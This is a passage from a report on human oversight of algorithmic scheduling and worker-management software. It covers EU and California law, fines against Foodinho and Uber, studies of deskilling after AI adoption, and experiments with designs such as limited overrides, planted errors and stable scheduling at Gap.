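The software rescaled each measure from 0 for the lowest courier in the city to 5 for the highest. If customer ratings in a city ranged only from 4 to 5, a courier with 4.2 would count as 1 and one with 4.8 would count as 4. In Florence this would separate their overall scores by about one point, instead of the 0.2 the original ratings would justify. A courier could see his thumbs up and thumbs down but couldn't connect them to particular orders, so he could say little about any specific rating. If he disagreed, he could only lodge a general complaint.

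Italy's privacy authority fined Foodinho €5 million in 2024 over its handling of more than 35,000 couriers' data, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). Three years after the first fine, the authority again found that Foodinho had not secured couriers' rights to human intervention and to contest decisions. It ordered the company to rewrite its messages and have properly trained operators check the algorithm's decisions, QuotidianoPiù (2024) reported.

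### The 2026 fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations of drivers between 2018 and 2022, following a complaint from France. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority, summarises the findings. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

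Uber says it will appeal and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Toby Sterling's Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) includes Uber's defence that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief and that people reviewed those cases before any permanent deactivation. Uber also says few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe deactivated for low ratings in 2021. But that number covers only one year and one of the two grounds.

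The dispute over temporary suspensions is mainly about whether they are serious enough to need a human decision, since Uber stresses in its defence that they were brief. The authority decided that they are serious enough, because a suspended driver can't earn. If courts agree, a company can't wait until it makes a suspension permanent to have a person review it. The dispute over permanent deactivations for low ratings is about what happened, so Uber would need the kind of records it failed to produce in 2023.

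The fine may be overturned. PPC Land cites an analysis that found close to 40% of the value of announced GDPR fines was annulled or under challenge in May 2026. It also reports that, according to the authority, Uber has stopped the practice. A class action brought by WIE International, a Dutch foundation, may test Uber's systems more widely. It covers drivers in seven countries, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

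In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to let a company automate a decision even if a human could have made it. A draft from the member states in early 2026 appears to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### Scheduling under the AI Act

The GDPR regulates particular decisions, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates systems by their purpose. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires employers using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Staying alert may achieve little alone, because professionals warned that an AI might lead them to discriminate still followed it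 as often as they followed a fair one.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 (Steptoe, *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*), but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems.

The Act's employment category includes AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. Software that uses expected customer numbers to calculate that a shop needs six cashiers, then schedules whoever is available, may fall outside it. If the software gave the busiest hours to the fastest cashiers, it would probably be high-risk. A worker could still argue that the first kind of software is covered, because the category also includes AI that makes decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, and her hours are one of those terms.

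This boundary could affect how companies build their software. Amazon's managers complained that its staffing tool ignored differences between workers. If an employer in Europe responded to such a complaint by adding each worker's speed, the tool would fall into the high-risk category and the employer would have to provide proper oversight. The employer could avoid this by leaving the speeds out and accepting worse schedules.

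### A right to a competent reviewer

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, sets the most detailed requirements for reviewers. Under Article 10, platforms must have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to oversee automated decisions and override them. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat these staff for overriding a decision. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved.

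Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it. If they ask for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. The right to an explanation covers decisions that software only supported, so a platform can't avoid it by having someone click "approve". Metikoš worried that the GDPR allowed this.

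Two weeks is quick for a closed account but useless for a shift that starts tomorrow.

Few couriers can rely on these rules yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) said in October that none had fully done so. By late November, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted three that had: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Eight, including Germany, had not published a draft.

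Lithuania joined them in time for the deadline, making four, according to a Digital Platform Observatory analysis reported in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The Hungarian news site 444, in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive, and about ten states had finished consultations or published plans. The European Commission can take late states to court, and the court can fine them. Until a state acts, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform, but can still use the GDPR.

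Most shops would fall outside the EU directive on platform work. According to Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*, a platform must, among other things, provide a service at a customer's request and at least partly by electronic means, such as an app. A supermarket with automated rotas doesn't fit that definition, but a cleaning firm that takes bookings on its website and lets software assign the cleaners might.

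### California's law on firing and discipline

A 2025 California bill, SB 7, would have limited employers' use of AI in scheduling, discipline and firing, according to Fisher Phillips' *Employer guide to California's new workplace laws coming in 2026*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. HR Dive reported that he objected to notice requirements for "even the most innocuous tools" and to restrictions he considered too broad.

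Governor Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. New California laws take effect on 1 January 2027 unless they set another date (California Employment Law Report, *2027's potential new employment laws are sitting on Governor Newsom's desk*, 2026). SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline someone. If an automated system was the main evaluator, a person must review and corroborate the decision, and the worker can ask to see the data behind it. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reproduces an article describing these requirements.

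The bill's duties concern firing and discipline, not ordinary scheduling. The president of the union federation that sponsored the bill spoke of oversight for decisions that affect a worker's "paycheck or livelihood", which could describe a cut in hours. But the duties would probably not help a cashier if software cut her from 30 hours to 12 because of low sales forecasts. She would have a better argument if the software cut her hours because she had been late, since that looks like a punishment.

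### Conditions and gaps

The European laws come close to the five conditions for a working override, but they don't cover them equally.

| Condition | GDPR, as regulators read it | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Reviewer can change the decision | Overseer can override the output | Reviewer can override the decision |
| Information | Reviewer considers more than the algorithm's inputs | Overseer can interpret the output and understands the system's limits | Platform must be able to explain the decision |
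| Time | Dutch guidance warns about time pressure | No minimum time | Enough staff, but no minimum time |
| Skill | Competence | Competence and training | Competence and training |
| No penalty | No express protection | No express protection | Protection from dismissal, discipline and other mistreatment |

California's rule that a person must corroborate the decision mainly concerns information, since she needs some evidence besides the software's output.

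Authority to override is the easiest condition to satisfy on paper. Managers at Amazon's BFI4 warehouse had that authority in 2019, but their bosses told them not to use it. Only the directive directly protects reviewers whose employers think they override too often. A target for fewer interventions, like the one in Amazon's planning documents, might breach that protection if a platform gave reviewers lower ratings for missing it. The requirement to give reviewers enough time is harder to enforce, because a platform can employ what looks like enough reviewers and then give each of them 200 cases a day.

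The laws also cover some stages of scheduling better than others:

| What the software does | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act's employment category | Platform Work Directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts 240 customers and asks for 6 cashiers | No, since it decides nothing about a particular person | Probably not | No |
| Fills the 6 places by availability | Only if the effect is serious and nobody really reviews it | Probably not | No |
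| Gives fewer hours to cashiers with low performance scores | More likely, if nobody really reviews it | Yes | No |
| Suspends a courier's account | Yes, on the Dutch authority's reading, if nobody reviews it | Probably, if it acts on the courier's behaviour | Yes, and a human must decide |

The manager with the closed street would first want to change the forecast, but none of these laws gives her a right to do that. She needs her employer's permission. If she changes the forecast and sends three cashiers home, Article 22 gives them no right to contest the decision, because a person made it. They would have to rely on their contracts or on ordinary employment law.

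## Before-and-after studies: whether people lose the skill to overrule the system

The EU's AI Act and Platform Work Directive require competent people to oversee software, but someone who was competent when the software arrived may not be five years later. Deskilling can take two forms: people lose a skill, or newcomers never acquire it. A company can also end up with nobody who could take over from the software, even if no individual has forgotten anything, because the people who knew how to do the work may have left.

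Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | What to compare | What can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People lose a skill | The same people working unaided, before and after they use the software | The cases may change at the same time |
| Newcomers never acquire it | Learners who work with or without the software at random, then take a test without it | A test on the same day can't show what lasts |
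| The organisation can't take over | How the work goes when the software is gone | One failure may have other causes |

### Polish doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose a skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors use a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

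In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the unaided examinations from about the last three months before the AI arrived with those from about the first three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

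Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and the caseload changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The doctors may not have been busier overall, since the waiting-list patients took places previously used for screening, but these patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

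Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They reply that the later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and that the drop remained after they adjusted for age, sex and alarming symptoms. But they could adjust only for what was in the records, and the reason for the examination was missing for 37% of patients. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

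The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of unaided examinations before the AI was introduced. In earlier trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, the AI should have made up for much of the loss. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have looked less carefully even with the AI on. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the AI's benefit, because the doctors in them may also have become worse at unaided examinations.

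Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. The same argument gives reason to doubt that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma. The researchers suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. A loss of attention does as much harm while it lasts as a loss of skill, but it could be much quicker to reverse.

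### After the AI was gone

A Norwegian trial tested whether the effect lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

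| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did about as well after the AI as before it. The estimate is compatible with a fall of up to 24% in their odds of finding a polyp, but not with one as large as the 31% fall in the Polish study. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures.

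Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may fade once people no longer have the AI. This would fit a loss of attention better than a loss of skill. The effect would still matter to most employers, because they don't plan to remove their software.

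Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, a search found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

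### Learning with an assistant

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss. On average, about 17 months passed between the doctors' first and last phases, and the study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used the AI, so nobody can tell whether they would have improved more without it. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

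*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) compared programmers who had an AI assistant with programmers who did not. It gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they could find errors, read code and understand the concepts, which are the skills someone would need to check an AI's work. It did not test code writing.

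The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points instead of 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, so they had more practice at fixing them. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions to the AI.

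Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% |
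| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. Programmers were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, but those with AI chose how to use it. Those who wanted to understand Trio might have scored well anyway, so the difference may not be due to asking for explanations.

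Other randomised studies have found conflicting overall effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, where access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, assistance improved performance at the time but harmed it afterwards, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Similarly, participants in Contractor and Reyes's experiment who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

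Some evidence from medical training is also favourable. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later examinations than those who had trained conventionally. However, the study reviewed the records of only six doctors, so one or two unusually good trainees could account for the result.

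All these learners could have benefited somewhat from the AI by thinking about its output. A new shop manager who sees only "6 cashiers" has much less to think about. She is most like the programmers who had the AI write all the code, except that she doesn't even have to ask for the rota. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that need less human participation to do more harm to learning. But their experiment lasted about an hour, while a manager has months to notice that the rota is always short on Saturdays and think about why.

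### An accounting firm without its software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm in northern Europe, identified by a pseudonym, that had lost the ability to perform a service it sold to clients. From 2008 its accountants used specialised software to manage clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. This work is difficult because accounting rules and tax rules can spread an asset's cost over time differently. For example, a client might write off €1,000 of a machine's cost this year in its accounts and €2,500 for tax. Someone has to record the €1,500 difference and track it for years.

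The software did all of this and produced a finished tax report. It could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. In 2015 the firm replaced it with a general accounting system that couldn't do this work, so the accountants had to do it in spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask about figures that didn't match. Nobody had been recording the differences, and one accountant said they "kind of didn't even know" that the old software had done so.

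All three kinds of loss seem to have contributed. One accountant with 15 years at the firm used to handle fixed assets but now felt unsure how to. Two others had started around the time the software arrived and had never learned the finer points. The firm had also made a single employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and passing them on to everyone else, and that employee left soon after the change. The head of the unit knew the subject well, but the firm still had to call in consultants from the old software's maker to trace the errors.

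Relying on one expert is risky even if she forgets nothing. If each trained person has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, a firm with one such person has the same chance of losing all its expertise that year. With three, the chance is below 1% if they leave independently.

This is good evidence that the firm couldn't take over from its software, because it tried and failed. The evidence is weaker on how much any individual forgot, because Rinta-Kahila and colleagues arrived after the software had gone and had no earlier test of anyone's skill. They interviewed 16 people, 13 of them at the firm. They learned of the problem by chance, while studying automation in general. They point out that few firms would willingly disclose such a failure, so its rarity in the literature is weak evidence of how often it happens.

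### What a scheduler needs to know

None of these studies tested shop managers or dispatchers, so applying their findings to scheduling requires some inference. A manager whose software writes the rota stops practising some parts of the skill but still uses others, so it helps to consider the parts separately.

| What a manager needs to know | Example | Whether she still practises it |
| --- | --- | --- |
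| Local demand | A street market brings more people past the door | Yes, if she spends time on the shop floor |
| Her staff | Two of the cashiers work badly together | Yes |
| How many staff a given demand needs | Four cashiers for 30 customers an hour leave some slack for queues | Only if she compares the rota with the queues |
| The rules | How many hours a person may work in a day | Hardly, because the software applies them |
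| How to build a whole rota | Covering Saturday without leaving Monday short | Only when she writes one by hand |

The first two rows list the private information that makes her overrides useful, which she learns by working in the shop. The software doesn't take that away, but an employer could, for instance by having one planner at head office approve the rotas of 30 shops that the planner never visits.

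The accounting case applies best to the last two rows. Scheduling software also takes many small steps that few people look at, such as deciding when to round 3.7 cashiers up to 4. If the system fails, a manager who has never seen those steps could, like the accountants, leave some out without knowing it and write a rota that looks complete but gives someone an illegally long day.

Bainbridge's worry about lost practice matters less if managers edit generated rotas even roughly as often as C5i claims. But frequent editing may not make them better at it. Radiologists who reordered their scans improved only slowly with experience, and a manager gets only one chance a year to learn how Christmas affects her shop.

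The Polish result carries over less well to scheduling. A doctor searches each patient for something small that may not be there, and a lapse of attention goes unnoticed, whereas a manager who writes a bad rota soon sees a queue form. Checking generated rotas is more like the doctors' task, because most rotas are fine and nothing on the screen marks the bad ones.

A retailer could measure the skill directly by choosing a past week with known hourly customer counts, giving managers the information available at the time, and asking them to write a rota by hand. It could then show them generated rotas for other weeks, some of them wrong, and see which of the wrong ones they catch. If the software happened to reach some shops a year before others, comparing those shops would show whether using it had weakened managers' ability to write rotas or spot bad ones. Managers hired since the software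 arrived would need a separate comparison, because they may never have had these skills.

### When the loss is worth it

Less skilled people can perform much better with software and still be unable to correct the software. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which an AI assistant helped call-centre workers resolve 15% more issues, and less experienced workers benefited most. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training, because the consultants' new abilities disappeared when they lost the tool.

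A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose software gets 95 of 100 rotas right. A new manager working by hand gets 70 right, and an experienced one gets 90. With the software, the new manager approves everything and gets 95. The experienced manager corrects three of the five errors, introduces no new ones, and gets 98. The software helps the new manager far more, even though only the experienced one can usefully overrule it. If every manager eventually becomes like the new one, the shops will get 95 rotas right instead of 98, which is still better than the 90 an experienced manager gets by hand.

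Some skills are not worth keeping. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of changing gears by hand and cursive writing, and note that maintaining an obsolete skill takes time people could spend learning something more useful. They consider the loss a problem when people remain responsible for work they no longer understand. Even in the accounting firm, the manager thought the software highly beneficial, according to Rinta-Kahila (2024). The software had worked well for seven years, and the trouble began when the firm replaced it.

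Writing a whole rota by hand may be one of those obsolete skills for a shop. Suppose a manager practised it for three hours a month, and the system failed for one week every five years. She would practise for 180 hours to prepare for that week, when she could instead reuse the previous week's rota and adjust it. But she may need to judge every week whether six cashiers are too many for Thursday. She can be good at that without being able to fill 50 shifts from a blank sheet, provided she knows roughly how many customers a cashier can serve and often finds out whether her estimates were right.

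## Trials of designs meant to keep human judgement in use

A manager who can tell that six cashiers are too many still needs a way to act on that judgement and a reason to keep exercising it. Her employer can provide both by changing the software, the pay or how it organises work. Researchers have tested some of these designs in randomised experiments, while others are only recommendations.

### Small changes to a forecast

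People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when its mistakes are smaller than their own. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether letting people change the output would reduce this. They asked 288 participants to forecast 20 high-school students' ranks on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told everyone that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned up to $5 for accuracy.

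Most participants had to choose in advance between the model's forecasts and their own. Only 32% of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts chose to use them, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. Participants with either kind of control also made smaller errors than those with none.

How far people could adjust a model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In another experiment, with 816 people recruited online, 47% of those offered a model they couldn't change chose to use it. Among those who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%. In a third experiment, people who had been free to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to choose the model again.

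These results support giving people a limited override, but mainly because it persuaded them to use their own judgement less. The participants had no private information, and those who made all the forecasts themselves did worse. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse, but they expected the benefit of getting people to use the algorithm to outweigh that loss.

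A shop manager usually has no such choice, because the software writes the rota whether or not she agrees. The benefit could still arise where managers would otherwise use workarounds. The Amazon managers who hid hours had in effect rejected the staffing plan, and some of them might have followed most of it if they had been openly allowed to make small changes.

The finding about limits is also worrying. If a 2-percentile adjustment gains people's acceptance about as well as a 10-percentile one, an employer can satisfy them with an override too small to correct a serious error. Suppose head office lets the manager change the customer forecast by up to 10%. On the day of the street closure, she can lower it from 240 to 216, or 54 an hour. That calls for 5.4 cashiers, which the software rounds up to 6, so the rota stays the same despite her override.

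A limit on the number of changes, like the two-product limit in the vending-machine experiment, still allows one large correction. An employer could also set a tight limit for ordinary days and lift it when the manager reports an unusual event. Similarly, the car-parts retailer that lost money from overrides could have allowed them only for growth-stage products.

### Asking for the fact instead of a new number

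A manager who halves the forecast because of the closed street knows that the street will close, but she is only guessing that half the customers will stay away. The software could let her enter the closure and then estimate the effect itself.

She would enter a closure for roadworks on Thursday from 2 to 6 pm. The software would first check whether head office had already entered it, to avoid counting it twice. It would then look up earlier roadworks outside similar shops. If customer numbers had fallen by an average of 40% on those days, the forecast would drop from 240 customers to 144, or 36 an hour, which would require 3.6 cashiers, rounded up to 4.

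If the council is closing the street for a market, she enters that instead. If past markets raised customer numbers by 25%, the forecast rises to 300 customers, or 75 an hour, and the software calculates that 8 cashiers are needed. The right number depends on why the street is closing, and she can find that out more easily than she can estimate the effect on trade.

The gain in accuracy can be large. Suppose again that the forecast is typically off by 30 customers on an ordinary day and that an event shifts the number by 60. The manager's estimate of this shift is typically off by 40. If the software can use past events to estimate the shift to within about 20, the typical misses on the day of an event are as follows.

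| What happens | Average squared miss | Typical miss, in customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody adjusts the forecast | 900 + 3,600 = 4,500 | 67 |
| The manager enters her own number | 900 + 1,600 = 2,500 | 50 |
| The manager enters the fact and the software estimates its effect | 900 + 400 = 1,300 | 36 |

The change would also remain after the next run, because it is part of the forecast, and the company would have one more closure to learn from. A manager could enter a false closure to get the rota she wants, just as she could enter a false closing time. But head office can check a closure with the council more easily than it can check her feeling that Thursday will be slow.

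This design works badly for events the software has no data on. If a pipe bursts outside the shop for the first time, the manager's guess may be better than any average of past roadworks. A fixed menu of events would also cause problems, as it did for the Polish clerks with their 22 answers and for the Foodinho employee who had to record a courier's death as "other". The manager would still need a way to change the number directly.

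The evidence for asking managers for facts is indirect. In the first car-parts experiment, profitability fell by 5.77% when merchants could override the tool's decisions. In the second, it rose by 4.92% when they could adjust only the forecasts fed into the algorithm. This favours letting people change the software's inputs, but the merchants in the second experiment entered new numbers, not facts. In the experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people who knew which inputs the algorithm used were less likely to average its forecast with their own out of habit. That is a reason to show the manager a line such as "street closures: none entered" beside the 240, even if the software can't estimate a closure's effect.

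### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also use what they call cognitive forcing to make people think before they accept software's output. For example, the software can prompt people for their own estimate first or hide its recommendation for a minute.

In Agudo and colleagues' experiment with criminal cases, many people who judged correctly at first changed their answer after seeing the AI's wrong rating. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, hiding the AI's probability when its confidence was low made no measurable difference.

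An employer could make better use of a manager's first judgement by recording it and asking someone else to settle any large disagreement with the software. Suppose 10 of 100 rotas are wrong, and the manager's estimate differs widely from the software's on 7 of those and on 18 of the good ones. A second person would then check 25 rotas instead of all 100 and see 7 of the 10 wrong ones. This would work only if the second person had time and didn't simply side with the software.

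The main drawback is the time this takes the manager. If each estimate takes her a minute, estimating all 60 hourly slots in a week takes an hour. Asking her only about the three slots where the software's estimates are least certain takes three minutes. She could compare her estimates with the customer counts a week later, which would give her some of the practice that she doesn't get from approving finished rotas.

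Passi and Singh (2026) argue more generally for deliberate friction in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society. They studied a biology laboratory that was evaluating AI agents, programs that turn a person's goal into a plan and carry it out. They recommend showing people a few cues they can act on instead of everything the agent does.

One agent had to work out from video when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. Before looking at the results, a researcher checked a simple graph of the left and right front legs. If the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. A shop's equivalent might be a graph of Thursday's hourly forecast beside the counts from the last four Thursdays, which a manager could check in seconds.

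People can catch only some errors with a graph like this. The laboratory's agents sometimes mixed up two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. This shifted every label by one frame, but the graph still looked plausible. A manager would notice a missing lunchtime rush on such a graph, but it could look normal on the day of a street closure that nobody had entered.

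### Paying people to catch planted errors

Paying a bonus for good results becomes very expensive when software is nearly always right. In the earlier example, the employer paid about $125 per rota to get a check that takes $1 of effort.

Auditing a random sample doesn't solve this. If head office inspects one rota in ten and pays the person reviewing them for each correct one, about 99% of those inspected will be correct whether or not she has looked at them. Yin and colleagues' proof that paying for accuracy gets ever more expensive also applies to such spot checks.

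In one proposed design, the computer deliberately shows a wrong output on a small random share of tasks for which the employer already knows the right answer. Workers earn a bonus only for getting those tasks right. They can't tell in advance which tasks these are, so they have a reason to check everything.

Write ρ for the share of rotas with a planted error. Checking then pays her if the bonus b satisfies

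b ≥ c / (ρq)

where c is the cost of a check and q is the probability that a check catches an error. This is the earlier formula with the software's error rate p replaced by ρ, which the employer controls. With c = $1, q = 0.8 and ρ = 5%, she needs a bonus of $25. She earns it on 4% of rotas, so the employer pays an average of $1 per rota. That cost stays the same however good the software becomes.

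An employer who plants errors in rotas has to prevent some side effects. If the person checking the rotas has a 20% chance of missing an error, she misses planted errors in 1% of rotas and real ones in only 0.2%. The software therefore has to restore the correct rota before anyone turns up for work. If she gets the bonus just for flagging a planted error, she could flag every rota without looking and earn an average of $1.25 for each. Yin and colleagues avoid this by paying only for the right answer, but a rota may have several good answers. The employer might instead have to deduct something for false alarms, which would penalise only bad overrides.

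People may also learn to recognise the planted errors. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the software made in the past, since these look natural. A retailer, for example, could reuse forecasts that turned out badly wrong. Bainbridge's objection that a higher failure rate makes people distrust the computer still applies, although the manager would at least know that some of the errors were deliberate.

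Yin and colleagues tested this scheme without workers, by applying it to an existing opinion survey and a set of protein data and assuming a formula for how hard people would work for a given bonus. They calculated that their method, which also chooses which items people should label, would cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the protein data. The test supports the arithmetic but does not show how managers would respond.

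Planted errors would be useful even without a bonus, because they measure the share of errors a manager catches. If she catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%.

### Steadier shifts at Gap

The designs so far mainly help managers. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment at the clothing chain Gap that also gave workers more influence over when they worked. Between November 2015 and August 2016, 19 shops around San Francisco and Chicago tried new scheduling practices, while 9 others served as a comparison group. The researchers assigned 25 of the 28 shops at random. The other three had helped to develop the practices and kept using them.

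All Gap's American shops had already begun to publish schedules two weeks ahead and had stopped using on-call shifts, which a manager could cancel at a few hours' notice. The 19 shops added five practices:

- Workers could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager, and managers could use it to offer extra shifts.
- Shifts had more regular start and end times.
- Each worker's days and times varied less from week to week.
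- A core group got a loose guarantee of at least 20 hours a week.
- Thirteen of the shops got extra staff hours at times when they seemed understaffed.

Gap's software kept generating schedules as before, and managers who adopted the practices overrode part or all of them more than half the time. They had good reason to, since the software didn't factor in workers' skills and managers could reuse last week's schedule only by overriding the software.

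*Doing Well by Doing Good*, the journal article on the experiment, reports that productivity rose by 5.1% and sales by 3.3%, while labour fell by 1.8%. These estimates cover every shop assigned to the new practices, however fully its manager adopted them. Equitable Growth reports a gain of 16.4% from models that took adoption into account. A chain that asks its managers to try the practices is likely to see a gain closer to 5.1%, because some managers won't adopt them all.

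The only direct expense was about $31,200 for extra staff hours, though managers also spent time on the changes. Williams and colleagues estimated that the 19 shops gained $2.9 million in revenue, not profit, over 35 weeks. They based this on a 7% rise in median sales, about twice the journal's estimate. They also warned that Gap might have to upgrade or replace its software to make the same changes in all its shops.

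The experiment is good evidence for the package but doesn't show how much overriding the schedules contributed. Managers in the comparison shops could also change the software's schedules. The gain might have come from steadier shifts, extra staff at busy times or workers swapping shifts they couldn't manage. Gap would have needed to give some shops only the app to isolate the effect of workers' control.

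Workers in the 19 shops reported more control over their hours and more predictable schedules. But consistency improved only modestly, and the average worker didn't get more hours. About half the staff answered the surveys, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

Williams and colleagues also found that changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the weekly variation in staff hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which gave them inaccurate delivery information, changed promotions at the last minute and sent executives to visit. One manager had four days' notice of a visit and added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare. Head office could have entered the visit in the software weeks earlier if it had already decided on it.

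Although the trial succeeded, Gap shortened the notice period for schedules from two weeks to ten days when the study ended, and HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that the company hadn't committed to stable scheduling.

### When managers keep changing a published schedule

Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* describes a narrower experiment at a women's clothing chain. Randomly chosen shops published four weeks of schedules at the start of each month, while the others published each week's schedule a few days ahead. Managers largely complied, and many came to like the new system, but at the end of the experiment workers in the two groups found their schedules equally predictable.

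Part of the reason was that schedules were published monthly, so workers still had only a few days' notice of the first shifts in each month. Managers also kept changing the published schedules, often because head office had just told them about a sale or a delivery. These overrides were sensible from a manager's point of view, but they removed the benefit of early notice for a cashier who had arranged childcare around the published schedule.

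An employer could protect workers by letting managers change the schedule freely until a set date and requiring the worker's consent after that. A manager who learned on Wednesday of a street closure could then ask for volunteers to stay home on Thursday, perhaps with some pay, but couldn't cancel anyone's shift. Neither experiment tested this rule.

### Care workers who plan their own shifts

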